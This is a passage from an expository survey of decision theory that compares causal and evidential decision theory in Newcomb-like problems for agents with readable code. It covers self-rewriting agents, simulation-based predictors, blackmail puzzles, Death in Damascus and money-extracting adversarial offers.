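By contrast, a predictor that relies only on age, sex and education may do well in a population where these facts correlate with how people choose, and EDT may then recommend one box. But teaching everyone EDT wouldn't change these facts, so the predictor would fill as many boxes as before. Δ is 0, and everyone who learned EDT would get $1,000 less than if they had followed CDT. Two predictors with the same record can therefore lead to opposite rankings of the theories, depending on whether their information is an effect of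 how the agent decides.

Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if agents have correct models of the world and their theory affects their winnings only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because the theory may also affect the winnings through the prediction.

The comparison ranks theories as policies for a population, not the acts open to an agent at noon. Sjölander chose this measure because the averages that CDT and EDT maximize compare acts, so they can't show which theory is better to have. A causal decision theorist could vote to teach EDT in schools and still take both boxes once the predictor had finished its work. A policy that reached the agent at 11:00 would also have no effect on the prediction, and CDT would come out $1,000 ahead.

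If a theory can recommend acting at random, the best theory may be one that sometimes takes one box and sometimes takes both. Suppose a theory makes agents take both boxes with probability s, and the predictor expects two-boxing with probability f(s). The average winnings are then xs + z(1 − f(s)). Raising s increases the average as long as f rises by less than x/z for each unit of s, so the best theory may lie where the slope of f equals x/z. In an extreme case, a predictor might read the randomizing instruction in the code and expect two-boxing only if s is above one half. An agent whose code took both boxes exactly half the time would then always find the million and would average $1,000,500. A predictor could prevent this by leaving the box empty for any program that randomizes.

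### Commitments before the prediction and before the cancer

A human agent can't swap its code at 8:30, but it may be able to bind itself in advance. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, used this possibility to argue that the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem differ in a way that matters to a decision. As Yudkowsky and Soares present the argument, someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments:

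- To take one box in Newcomb's problem, starting before the predictor makes its forecast.
- Not to smoke in the lesion case, starting before the cancer spreads.

The agent would accept the commitment to take one box, because it makes the predictor much more likely to put in the million. With a 99% accurate predictor, the commitment raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for it. The agent would refuse the commitment not to smoke, because it would lose $1,000 worth of pleasure and do nothing to prevent the cancer. Yet the two problems have the same payoff table, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a predictor must differ from a lesion in some way that matters to the decision.

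CDT can explain this difference by what each commitment causes. A commitment changes the brain or code that the predictor is about to read, but it doesn't change a lesion. The explanation also gives the right results when the details change. If the predictor looked only at a gene that the agent was born with, a commitment to take one box would be worthless, and a CDT agent would refuse to make it. If a surgeon removed the lesion from anyone who had sworn off smoking, a commitment not to smoke would be very valuable. So the argument shows that a CDT agent should treat the two cases differently beforehand, but not that it should do so once the predictor has left.

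In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess (2004) builds this change of advice into the solution by dividing the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gathered its information. In the first stage, you can still influence whether the predictor puts in the million, so you should commit yourself to taking one box. In the standard case, the predictor already has its information, and Burgess treats two-boxing as the rational option.

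Schwarz considers it uncontroversial to advise committing early to an act that will be irrational when the time comes, but only if committing means binding yourself so firmly that your future self becomes an automaton with no decision to make. Choosing to become such an automaton is a different choice from choosing between the boxes later, and it has different effects.

An agent that can only form an intention has a harder task. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess, 2012) compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. You receive the money before the afternoon and keep it whether or not you drink. Burgess concludes that you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. But it's hard to form the intention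 if you know you will have no reason to carry it out, and a predictor that reads your mind would notice that you don't really mean to take one box. A program can avoid this difficulty by changing its code.

Some critics of CDT reply that the best act must be the one that the best kind of agent performs. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* objects that this confuses choices with dispositions. Someone who takes both boxes and finds only $1,000 wishes she had had the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examined her and could then have taken both boxes anyway. She doesn't envy the one-boxer's choice. An agent whose code the predictor has read could fulfill that wish only if it malfunctioned at noon or its code changed after being copied.

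Viger, Hoefer and Viger accept that the choice and the prediction have a common cause but argue for taking one box. They hold that a rational person's mental states are psychologically coherent across time, and that a decision is an extended process, like a golf swing. An effective swing has to include a follow-through after the ball has left the club. On their view, the agent's choice likewise has to fit the earlier states from which the predictor made its forecast, so the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. A two-boxer can reply that the analogy supports taking both boxes. Golfers practise the follow-through because it goes with a good swing up to the moment of contact, but if someone caught the club just after that, the ball would still land in the same place. Coherence explains why a person who was going to take two boxes usually looked like a two-boxer earlier, but this is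 still a common-cause structure, with mental states in place of source code.

### What a CDT agent would rewrite itself to do

A program that can edit its own code can make a commitment without anyone offering it one. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday. One predictor copied its code on Monday, and another will copy it on Wednesday. Each is 99% accurate and will present the agent with a pair of boxes on Friday. Let e be the agent's credence that the Monday predictor's opaque box will be full.

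| New code | Expected from the Monday reader | Expected from the Wednesday reader |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes from each reader | e × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take one box from each reader | e × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes from the Monday reader and one from the Wednesday reader | e × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $990,000 |

The rewrite can influence what the Wednesday reader finds but not what the Monday reader found, so e is the same in every row. CDT recommends the code in the last row. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT* describes an agent of this kind, which takes one box if the predictor examined the new agent but takes both if the predictor examined the original and worked out what it would become.

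If the Monday reader is accurate, it will foresee the rewrite and usually leave its box empty. The agent can then expect $11,000 + $990,000 = $1,001,000. An agent whose original code led it to take only one box from each reader could expect $1,980,000.

The cut-off depends on causal influence, not on the date of the prediction. A predictor that copied the code on Monday but did not analyse it until Thursday would still count as a Monday reader, because the rewrite has no effect on its copy. If it also inspected the rewritten agent on Wednesday, the rewrite could affect its forecast, and the new code would take that influence into account.

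Soares and Fallenstein generalize this result. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will choose code that does whatever would have been best, judged by the causal effects of a choice made at t. The new agent does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began earlier. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a serious weakness because anyone who has kept the original code can put the agent into a problem that began before the rewrite.

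Their example is Retro Blackmail. A researcher has obtained a wealthy agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. The researcher knows this and takes it into account when using the original code to predict what the agent will do.

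An agent that would rewrite itself to refuse payment, given the chance, would never face the virus. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's forecast as fixed, because it comes from the agent's old code. If the virus is coming anyway, refusing costs $150 million and paying costs $100 million, so the rewrite can only make things worse. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain that the researcher expects it to pay would give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Applying CDT to rules doesn't help, since changing the agent's current rule doesn't change the old code either.

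Critics think the cut-off is arbitrary. Arbital describes the time when the new code is created as "a special moment of magical significance" to the new agent, and any agents it builds will treat the same moment as special. Soares and Fallenstein stress that the agent's preferences never change, although the code it would choose depends on whether it can choose before or after the copying. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a theory of rational choice should recommend its own use. Under CDT, agents should stop using the theory in future problems as soon as they can, but keep using it in any problem already under way.

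Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. The cut-off follows from the test that CDT applies to every other choice, so it isn't an extra assumption. It is no more arbitrary than the fact that fire insurance is worth buying before a fire but not after it. The Monday reader had finished copying before the agent could do anything about it, whereas the agent could act before the Wednesday reader finished.

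A fire doesn't depend on whether the owner would have bought insurance afterwards, but the Monday reader forecasts what the agent will do after the rewrite, and does so as accurately as the Wednesday reader. The comparison with insurance leaves out this difference, which matters to the critics. Whether the cut-off is arbitrary therefore depends on what a theory of choice should evaluate. If it should evaluate what a rewrite brings about, the cut-off isn't arbitrary, because the rewrite can affect only the Wednesday reader's prediction. The date of the copy has no importance of its own if the theory should instead evaluate how well agents with a given way of choosing tend to do.

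By CDT's own calculation, making an exception for the Monday reader is worth only $1,000. If keeping track of who had copied the code and when cost more than that, a CDT agent would write simpler code that takes only one box from every reader. An accurate Monday reader would foresee this and fill its box, and the agent would collect a million dollars that had played no part in its reasons for choosing the simpler code.

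## When the predictor runs the code: could the act be a cause of the prediction?

So far the predictor has analysed its copy of the code without running it. It could instead run the copy on a simulated version of the problem, see which boxes it takes, and fill the real box to match. The movement of the robot's hand at noon still has no effect on a prediction made at ten. But the agent making the choice may now be unable to tell whether it is in the robot at noon or in the predictor's computer at half past nine. If it is in the computer, its act causes the prediction. Some writers conclude that CDT then recommends taking one box.

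### Running, proving and counting

A predictor with the agent's source code could make its forecast in at least three ways:

- It could run the code, with the same inputs that the robot will receive at noon.
- It could prove what the code will output. A program might calculate for an hour, discard the results and return "both boxes", and an analyst who noticed this could prove the output without doing any of the calculations.
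- It could use statistics. If 99% of programs from the same company take both boxes, the predictor could forecast that this one will too.

Only running the code creates a second process that receives the problem and works out what to do. Some proofs trace a program step by step, so proving and running aren't always clearly distinct. But if the predictor used statistics or a short proof, no part of its work could be the agent that is now deliberating.

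For human agents, the predictor's accuracy may limit which methods it could be using. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that statistical methods can predict people's choices well enough for EDT to recommend one box, but can't predict them correctly 99.99% of the time. Someone's choice may depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil lead, so a predictor that accurate would have to simulate the person's thoughts and the room around them.

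In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines someone who counts the letters in a summer camp's name, a counsellor's name and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. He calls predicting such a choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it reliably could predict everything else about you. A commenter objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that people can base that choice on any memory they like. This shows that some people would be hard to predict without a simulation, but others may be easy to predict, and many programs are. A predictor's accuracy about a program therefore doesn't establish that the predictor ran it.

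### The calculation

Neal (2006) gives an early version of the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He reports that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on the idea twenty years earlier, and that Aaronson thought of it independently. Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so an accurate predictor contains a copy of you. Neal instead assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious and could not know that it was a simulation.

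Suppose the predictor runs the code once and fills the opaque box if and only if the agent in that run takes one box. In both that run and the original, the agent wants the original to receive as much money as possible. The table shows what the original receives.

| | Agent is the original, box full | Agent is the original, box empty | Agent is the simulated run, original will take one box | Agent is the simulated run, original will take both |
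|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is no longer better in every state. Let p be the agent's credence that it is the simulated run. The expected gain from taking one box is

p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000

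This is positive if p is above 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. If p is 1/2, the gain is $499,500.

EDT also recommends taking one box. When the simulation is almost perfect, EDT puts the gain at nearly $999,000, about twice CDT's figure. EDT's figure is higher because it treats one run's choice as evidence that the other run will choose the same way, while CDT counts only what the deliberating run causes.

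The argument doesn't make the robot's act a cause of the prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that the agent can influence either the physical choice or the prediction, but never both. The code is still a common cause of two separate events, and the agent doesn't know which of them is its own act.

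This uncertainty also weakens a well-known argument for taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box and would want you to take both, whatever it contains. Neal replies that if you are the simulated run, your friend may not be there, and that a friend who understood the situation would tell you to take one box.

### How likely is the agent to be the simulated run?

If the predictor always runs the code once, there are two runs, and a credence of 1/2 is natural. The answer is less obvious if the predictor only sometimes runs it. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On tails it runs the code and fills the box accordingly, and on heads it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time. The agent's situation resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes someone once or twice depending on a coin toss and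 erases her memory in between. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe when she wakes, and their two main answers give different credences here:

- Halfing keeps the credence in tails at 1/2, because the agent was going to face the boxes either way. It then divides this equally between the two runs, so p is 1/4.
- Thirding gives more credence to tails because it produces more runs. Tails gets 2/3, so p is 1/3.

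Taking one box is worth $249,250 more than taking both under halfing, and about $332,667 more under thirding. Before the coin toss, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $251,000, a difference of $499,000. Only thirding's figure gives this difference when multiplied by 1.5, the average number of runs.

The choice between thirding and halfing affects what the agent does only if the predictor rarely runs the code. Under thirding, CDT takes one box if the predictor runs the code more than 0.1% of the time, which makes the predictor more than 50.05% accurate. EDT has the same accuracy threshold in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Under halfing, CDT takes one box if the predictor runs the code more than about 0.2% of the time. An agent that suspects that the predictor ran its code can do the same calculation with its degree of suspicion in place of the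 frequency. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes only if it is very sure that the predictor used a proof or statistics.

### What the simulated run wants

A simulated run never spends the money, and the predictor will switch it off whatever it chooses. If it cares only about what happens to itself, its choice makes no difference to anything it values. It should then choose as if it were the original, in which case CDT recommends taking both boxes.

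Aaronson assumes that the simulated agent's goal is to maximize the real agent's earnings. In his 2006 paper, Neal suggests that the simulated agent might feel sympathy for the original, or that both might have meant to give the money to charity. His later paper, *When to take one box, when to take two*, doubts that a selfish simulated run is coherent. Who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about their present self would have no reason to care about their own future. But a future self will remember being the present one, while the original will never remember having been the simulation, so a simulated person could consistently care about their future self and not about the original. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail at the assumption that the simulated agent cares about the real one's earnings, but notes that a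 designer would probably want an agent to care about its real counterpart.

Whether a program has the same goal in both runs depends on how its designer specifies that goal. A program that maximizes the balance of a particular bank account does, but one that maximizes "the money I receive" may not. If p is 1/2, CDT still recommends one box as long as the simulated run values a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent to itself.

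### Could the agent be a rough simulation?

The argument also assumes that the agent can't tell which of the two runs it is in. This may be impossible to arrange for people. *When to take one box, when to take two* points out that quantum mechanics rules out perfect copying, and that even a small inaccuracy could change some people's choices. It is easy to arrange for a program in an artificial environment, because the predictor can run a duplicate with identical inputs on a faster computer. The paper leaves open whether a program should choose as a human would, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs amount to two conscious beings or one.

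A simulation might also predict the choice without being conscious. The paper suggests that someone who knows they are conscious could then rule out being the simulation, and should treat the prediction as they would one based on statistics. This reply is harder for a program to use. If its code calculates a credence that it is the simulated run, the predictor's computer does the same calculation and gets the same answer, whether or not either run is conscious. But if the predictor uses a simplified model that leaves out this calculation, the question of which run it is doesn't arise in the model.

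Cooper and colleagues consider extending the argument to predictors that don't simulate the agent. If what an agent should identify with depends only on behaviour or function, it might treat any accurate prediction of its act as a copy of itself. A CDT agent could then take one box even if the predictor had used a proof. However, the credence p would no longer measure the agent's uncertainty about where it is in the physical world. An agent that knows the predictor used a short proof has no physical reason to think it might be inside the predictor's computer.

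### Transparent boxes

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to forecast how the agent would respond to seeing the million, and an agent following CDT usually takes both boxes. But the predictor might make that forecast by simulating the agent seeing the million. An agent that sees the million may therefore be the simulated one.

Assume the simulation is accurate and the predictor makes no mistakes. If the agent's code takes one box on seeing the million, both runs will see it, so p is 1/2 and taking one box is again worth $499,500 more. If the code takes both boxes, the real box will be empty and only the simulated run will see a million. An agent that expected to take both would then conclude that it was the simulated run and should take one box instead. The predictor never simulates the case where the box is empty, so an agent that sees an empty box must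 be the original run and should take both.

A CDT agent that reasons this way carries out the plan it would have chosen before seeing the boxes. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* puts the probability of being in a simulation at 2/3 in one version, and adds that even a small probability would be enough, given how much more the million is worth.

### Several runs, and games between players

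A cautious predictor might run the code three times and go with the majority. *When to take one box, when to take two* works out what CDT recommends if the agent can randomize and each run takes one box with probability c. The agent's credence that it is the original is now 1/4. If it is one of the simulated runs, its choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2c(1 − c). The expected gain from taking one box is

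3/4 × 2c(1 − c) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

This is zero when c is about 0.99983. An agent that randomizes with this probability can expect $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if it always took one box. The paper's conclusion is that an agent shouldn't think of all the runs as one person who must make a single choice.

The same formula shows that the argument is fragile. If the code ignores random input, the three simulated runs always agree. No single run can change the majority, so taking one box comes out $250 worse and CDT recommends taking both. Running the code twice more, just to check for errors, would cost the agent almost a million dollars. Even if the agent can randomize, taking both boxes is also stable, because an agent that expects the other runs to take both can't change the majority either. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best policies are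 among those that CDT allows with suitable self-locating beliefs, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will settle on one of them.

The argument also applies to games in which one player simulates another. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The opponent runs the agent's code and copies its choice. Cooperating raises the agent's payoff by 3 if the agent is the simulated run and lowers it by 2 if the agent is the original, so a CDT agent cooperates if p is above 0.4. Its choice can therefore depend on whether it uses halfing or thirding. If the opponent runs the code 70% of the time and otherwise defects, a policy of cooperating is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and a policy of defecting is worth 2. Thirding makes p about 0.41 and the agent cooperates, but halfing makes p 0.35 and the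 agent defects. If both players tried to run each other's code before choosing, each run would start another and neither would finish, so at least one player must sometimes choose without simulating.

Cooper and colleagues apply the method to twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who face a similar game with the same payoffs. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. If Dorothea cooperates with probability c, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

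F(c) = 1/6 + 2c² − (4/3)c³

Theodora would behave this way if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so if Dorothea reasons as a thirder, her credence that she is simulated is 6/7. CDT allows her to cooperate about 88% of the time. This is also her best policy, worth about 2.19, compared with 2.08 for always cooperating or always defecting.

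But nobody has to simulate Dorothea in this story. The six simulations represent the dependence between the twins, and it is hard to see why she should believe she might be one of them. The method also has a mathematical limit. In some cases where F jumps from one value to another, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs always makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

### Same accuracy, different advice

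The following predictors are all 99% accurate. Each correctly identifies what the code will do but fills the box incorrectly 1% of the time. The agent knows the method, cares about the original's money, and runs code that ignores random input.

| How the predictor uses the code | CDT's choice | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Proves what it will output | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Runs it once | One box | $990,000 |
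| Runs it three times and follows the majority | Both boxes | $11,000 |

Critics can call it a defect that CDT's advice differs between rows, since the agent's output determines its expected winnings in the same way in each. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, argues that predictors should matter to a decision if and only if simulations do, using Lewis's observation that a predictor could work by making a replica of the agent and watching what it does. Lewis used this comparison to argue that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same problem, and he recommended taking both boxes and defecting. FDT avoids the difference between rows because, as Casper (2020) notes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, running the code is sufficient but not necessary for the kind of dependence FDT uses.

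A causal decision theorist can answer that the physical difference between the first two predictors should matter. A deliberating agent may be the process that fills the box if the predictor ran the code, but not if the predictor used a proof. *When to take one box, when to take two* adds that if only a simulation could make near-perfect predictions, the intuitive appeal of taking one box from a near-perfect predictor doesn't favour EDT over CDT, because CDT also recommends one box in that case.

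This answer doesn't cover the third predictor, because its simulated runs together determine whether the box is filled. CDT recommends taking both boxes because no single run's act would change the prediction if the others stayed the same. A defender of CDT has to accept that the runs can jointly determine the prediction even though none of them has any reason to take only one box.

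## What the test gains and costs an agent whose code is known

In Newcomb's problem, the worst a predictor can do is leave a box empty. Someone who has an agent's code can also work out which threats it would give in to and which bad bargains it would accept. CDT protects an agent from some of these threats and bargains and exposes it to others. In the cases below, the predictor analyses the code without running it, so the agent has no reason to think it might be a simulation.

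### Two kinds of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. It has heard a rumour about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and it gives a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the agent's code and can predict its choices perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if either of these is true:

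- There is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will refuse.

The message explains this rule without revealing which condition holds. An agent that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. Soares and Fallenstein call this case Evidential Blackmail.

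A CDT agent refuses, because the scandal doesn't depend on the payment. If s is its credence in the scandal after reading the message, paying costs $100 million + s × $150 million and refusing costs s × $150 million. Refusing is $100 million cheaper whatever s is. The difference between the two policies is almost as large:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
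| Pay | Message arrives, agent loses $100 million | No message, agent loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | No message, agent loses nothing | Message arrives, agent loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

According to Soares and Fallenstein, the tickle defence doesn't help EDT here. The agent's act and the scandal have no common cause that the agent could detect in itself. The correlation arises because the message is a common effect of the scandal and the researcher's forecast, and learning of a common effect makes its causes correlated.

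Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a version in which the rumour is that a house has termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and the letter asks for $1,000. People's willingness to pay when they get such a letter does not affect how many houses have termites, though Levinstein and Soares expect some readers to feel tempted to pay.

Soares and Fallenstein's second case, Counterfactual Blackmail, has the same virus, $100 million demand and cautious researcher as Retro Blackmail, but the agent gets no chance to rewrite itself. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying within that time.

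Once the virus is out, the damage depends on the payment. Paying costs at least $50 million less than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that the researcher expected to refuse would never face the demand and would lose nothing.

EDT also recommends paying, since the agent already knows that the virus is out. So the loss comes partly from choosing an act in light of what the agent has observed, not only from counting causal effects. A version of CDT that chooses a policy beforehand would refuse. An ordinary CDT agent would commit to refusing if it could do so before the researcher obtained its code.

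In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by giving a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, because avoiding the blackmail is no longer an option. He admits that he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept.

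Schwarz also points out that a designer can make an agent resist blackmail by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather suffer than submit. In the virus case, if the damage were exactly $150 million, the agent would refuse as long as it valued not giving in at more than $50 million. A researcher who found this preference in the code would leave the agent alone. This is useful advice for designers, but it doesn't help an agent that cares only about money.

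### Death in Damascus

In both blackmail cases, CDT gives the same advice whatever the agent believes about the forecast. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, its advice depends on that belief. In Levinstein and Soares's version, you are in Damascus when Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or you can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death decided yesterday which city to visit, based on a prediction of where you would be, and he can't change his plan. You value your life at $1,000 and will die if you are in the same city as Death.

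| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Let d be your credence that Death will be in Damascus:

- Stay: (1 − d) × $1,000
- Flee: d × $1,000 − $1

Fleeing is better if d is above 0.5005. Suppose Death relies on statistics about other travellers, and these make you 90% confident that he will be in Damascus. Fleeing is then worth $899 and staying $100. Deciding to flee doesn't change your estimate of where Death will be, so you can flee with a 90% chance of surviving.

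Suppose that Death has read your code and never makes a mistake. Your credence that he will be in Damascus must then equal your credence that you will stay. As you become surer that you will flee, you become surer that Death is in Aleppo, so staying starts to look better. If you lean towards staying, fleeing looks better. Philosophers call this decision instability.

Death's location doesn't depend causally on your act in either version. His access to your code matters because it makes your expectations about your own choice evidence about where he is. In Newcomb's problem, such evidence doesn't affect what a CDT agent does, because taking both boxes is better whatever the prediction was. But here, which city is better depends on where Death is.

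### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, considers decision instability a real problem for CDT and develops a deliberational decision theory to escape it. James Joyce has proposed a similar theory. Both use a model of deliberation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which an agent treats its own calculations as evidence about what it will do. Levinstein and Soares illustrate the procedure with an agent that starts out 90% confident of staying in Damascus:

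1. The agent calculates that staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899.
2. Since it believes that it acts rationally, it becomes more confident that it will flee, without becoming certain.
3. It raises its credence that Death is in Aleppo to match.
4. It recalculates, and repeats these steps until its credences stop changing.

If the agent's confidence that it will stay drops to 0.7, staying is worth $300 and fleeing $699, so it keeps moving towards fleeing. If its confidence drops to 0.4, staying is worth $600 and fleeing $399, so it moves back towards staying. It settles at 0.5005, where each act is worth $499.50. Under the theory, the agent should not act on its first calculation, because that calculation left out evidence it could get just by thinking further.

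The agent still has to choose a city. Levinstein and Soares report that Joyce permits either act at this point, and that Arntzenius takes the theory to settle only what the agent should believe. The agent calculates that each act is worth $499.50, although it knows that it will end up with $0 or −$1 because Death will be in whichever city it chooses.

Levinstein and Soares use a case of Arif Ahmed's to show how this can harm the agent. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and someone offers to sell the agent a coin for $1. Death can predict whether the agent will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If the agent picks the city by flipping the coin, it has an even chance of surviving, so buying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. But d and 1 − d can't both be below one half, so CDT always values at least one of the cities at $500 or more. CDT therefore recommends not buying the coin, and an agent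 that follows this recommendation is certain to die.

In another of their cases, Death on Olympus, accurate beliefs don't help either. The agent can go to either city for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If it dies on the mountain, it gets to talk to the gods, which it values at $1,501.

| | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
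| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death goes. A CDT agent therefore chooses a city and gets nothing, whereas an agent that climbed Olympus would get $500. Deliberating longer wouldn't change this, because no credence about Death's location makes climbing the best act.

### The adversarial offer

An agent pursued by Death has few good options, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the agent can avoid any loss by buying nothing. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

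The box that the buyer takes will contain $3 only if the seller was wrong, so a purchase is worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT uses this figure and recommends buying nothing. CDT doesn't, because the contents of the boxes don't depend on the purchase. It uses the buyer's credences before the choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted a purchase of the first or second box, and p₀ its credence that she predicted no purchase. Then:

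- The first box contains $3 with probability p₀ + p₂.
- The second box contains $3 with probability p₀ + p₁.

Because p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer takes a box and loses 25 cents on average. Once it has paid, the buyer also believes that its box is probably empty.

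The scheme needs little predictive skill. If the seller is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. By CDT's calculation, buying at least one of the boxes gains a cent or more on average, but the buyer actually loses about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict its choice perfectly, so the buyer loses the whole dollar every time.

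Deliberational CDT also incurs this loss, because the argument above holds for any credences, including those the buyer has when it finishes deliberating. At that point it will consider the two purchases equally likely and value each at $0.50. If it thought it would probably decline, it would expect both boxes to be full, and buying would look even better. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a rule that permits only ratifiable acts, those that CDT would still recommend to an agent sure of performing them. None of the three options is ratifiable, because an agent sure of buying one box would prefer the other, and an agent sure of declining would prefer to buy.

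A buyer that could toss an unpredictable coin would find the money half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But ordinary CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing a box directly. If a program broke ties alphabetically, for example, a seller who had read its code would know which box to leave empty. She could also empty both boxes if she saw the buyer toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so CDT would advise against it, and the buyer would choose a box predictably.

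A defender of CDT might reply that only an unpredictable agent follows the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a deterministic program with known code could then never follow CDT, which they find unsatisfactory.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case so that a CDT agent loses money for certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel the offer for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind itself on Monday to decline on Tuesday, and it knows it will buy a box if the offer goes ahead. On Monday it treats that purchase like any other future event, so it expects to lose 25 cents and pays 20 cents to avoid the loss. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

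In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice changes once a commitment can no longer influence the prediction. This can't explain the change here, because the seller made her prediction before either choice. CDT's advice on Monday differs from its advice on Tuesday only because CDT evaluates a present act differently from the same act in the future.

Arntzenius proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. EDT can violate this requirement. In his example, Mary faces a Newcomb problem with a 90% accurate predictor and prizes of $10 and $1. EDT values taking one box at $9 and taking both at $2, so Mary, following EDT, asks for one. If she types her choice into a computer and then sees what the boxes contain before anyone reads her instruction, she will wish she had asked for both, whatever she sees, and she knows this in advance. A CDT agent would have asked for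 both.

Arntzenius turns this into a principle about evidence. If an agent expects to learn something, its present valuation of an act should equal the average of the valuations it might have later. He shows that CDT satisfies the principle when the agent's list of possible causal situations is detailed enough. In the adversarial offer, the buyer can satisfy the principle and still know that it will regret whichever box it takes. Suppose the buyer is sure that the seller predicted a purchase and considers both purchases equally likely. It values the first box at $0.50. It will value that box at −$0.25 after buying it and at $1.25 after buying the other one, and these figures average $0.50.

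### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Critics of CDT have long asked two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. In a 1981 article named after the question, Lewis replied that the predictor reserves the riches for people it expects to choose irrationally. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a similar reply by Joyce, who holds that a two-boxer makes the best of its situation, which includes whatever is already in the opaque box.

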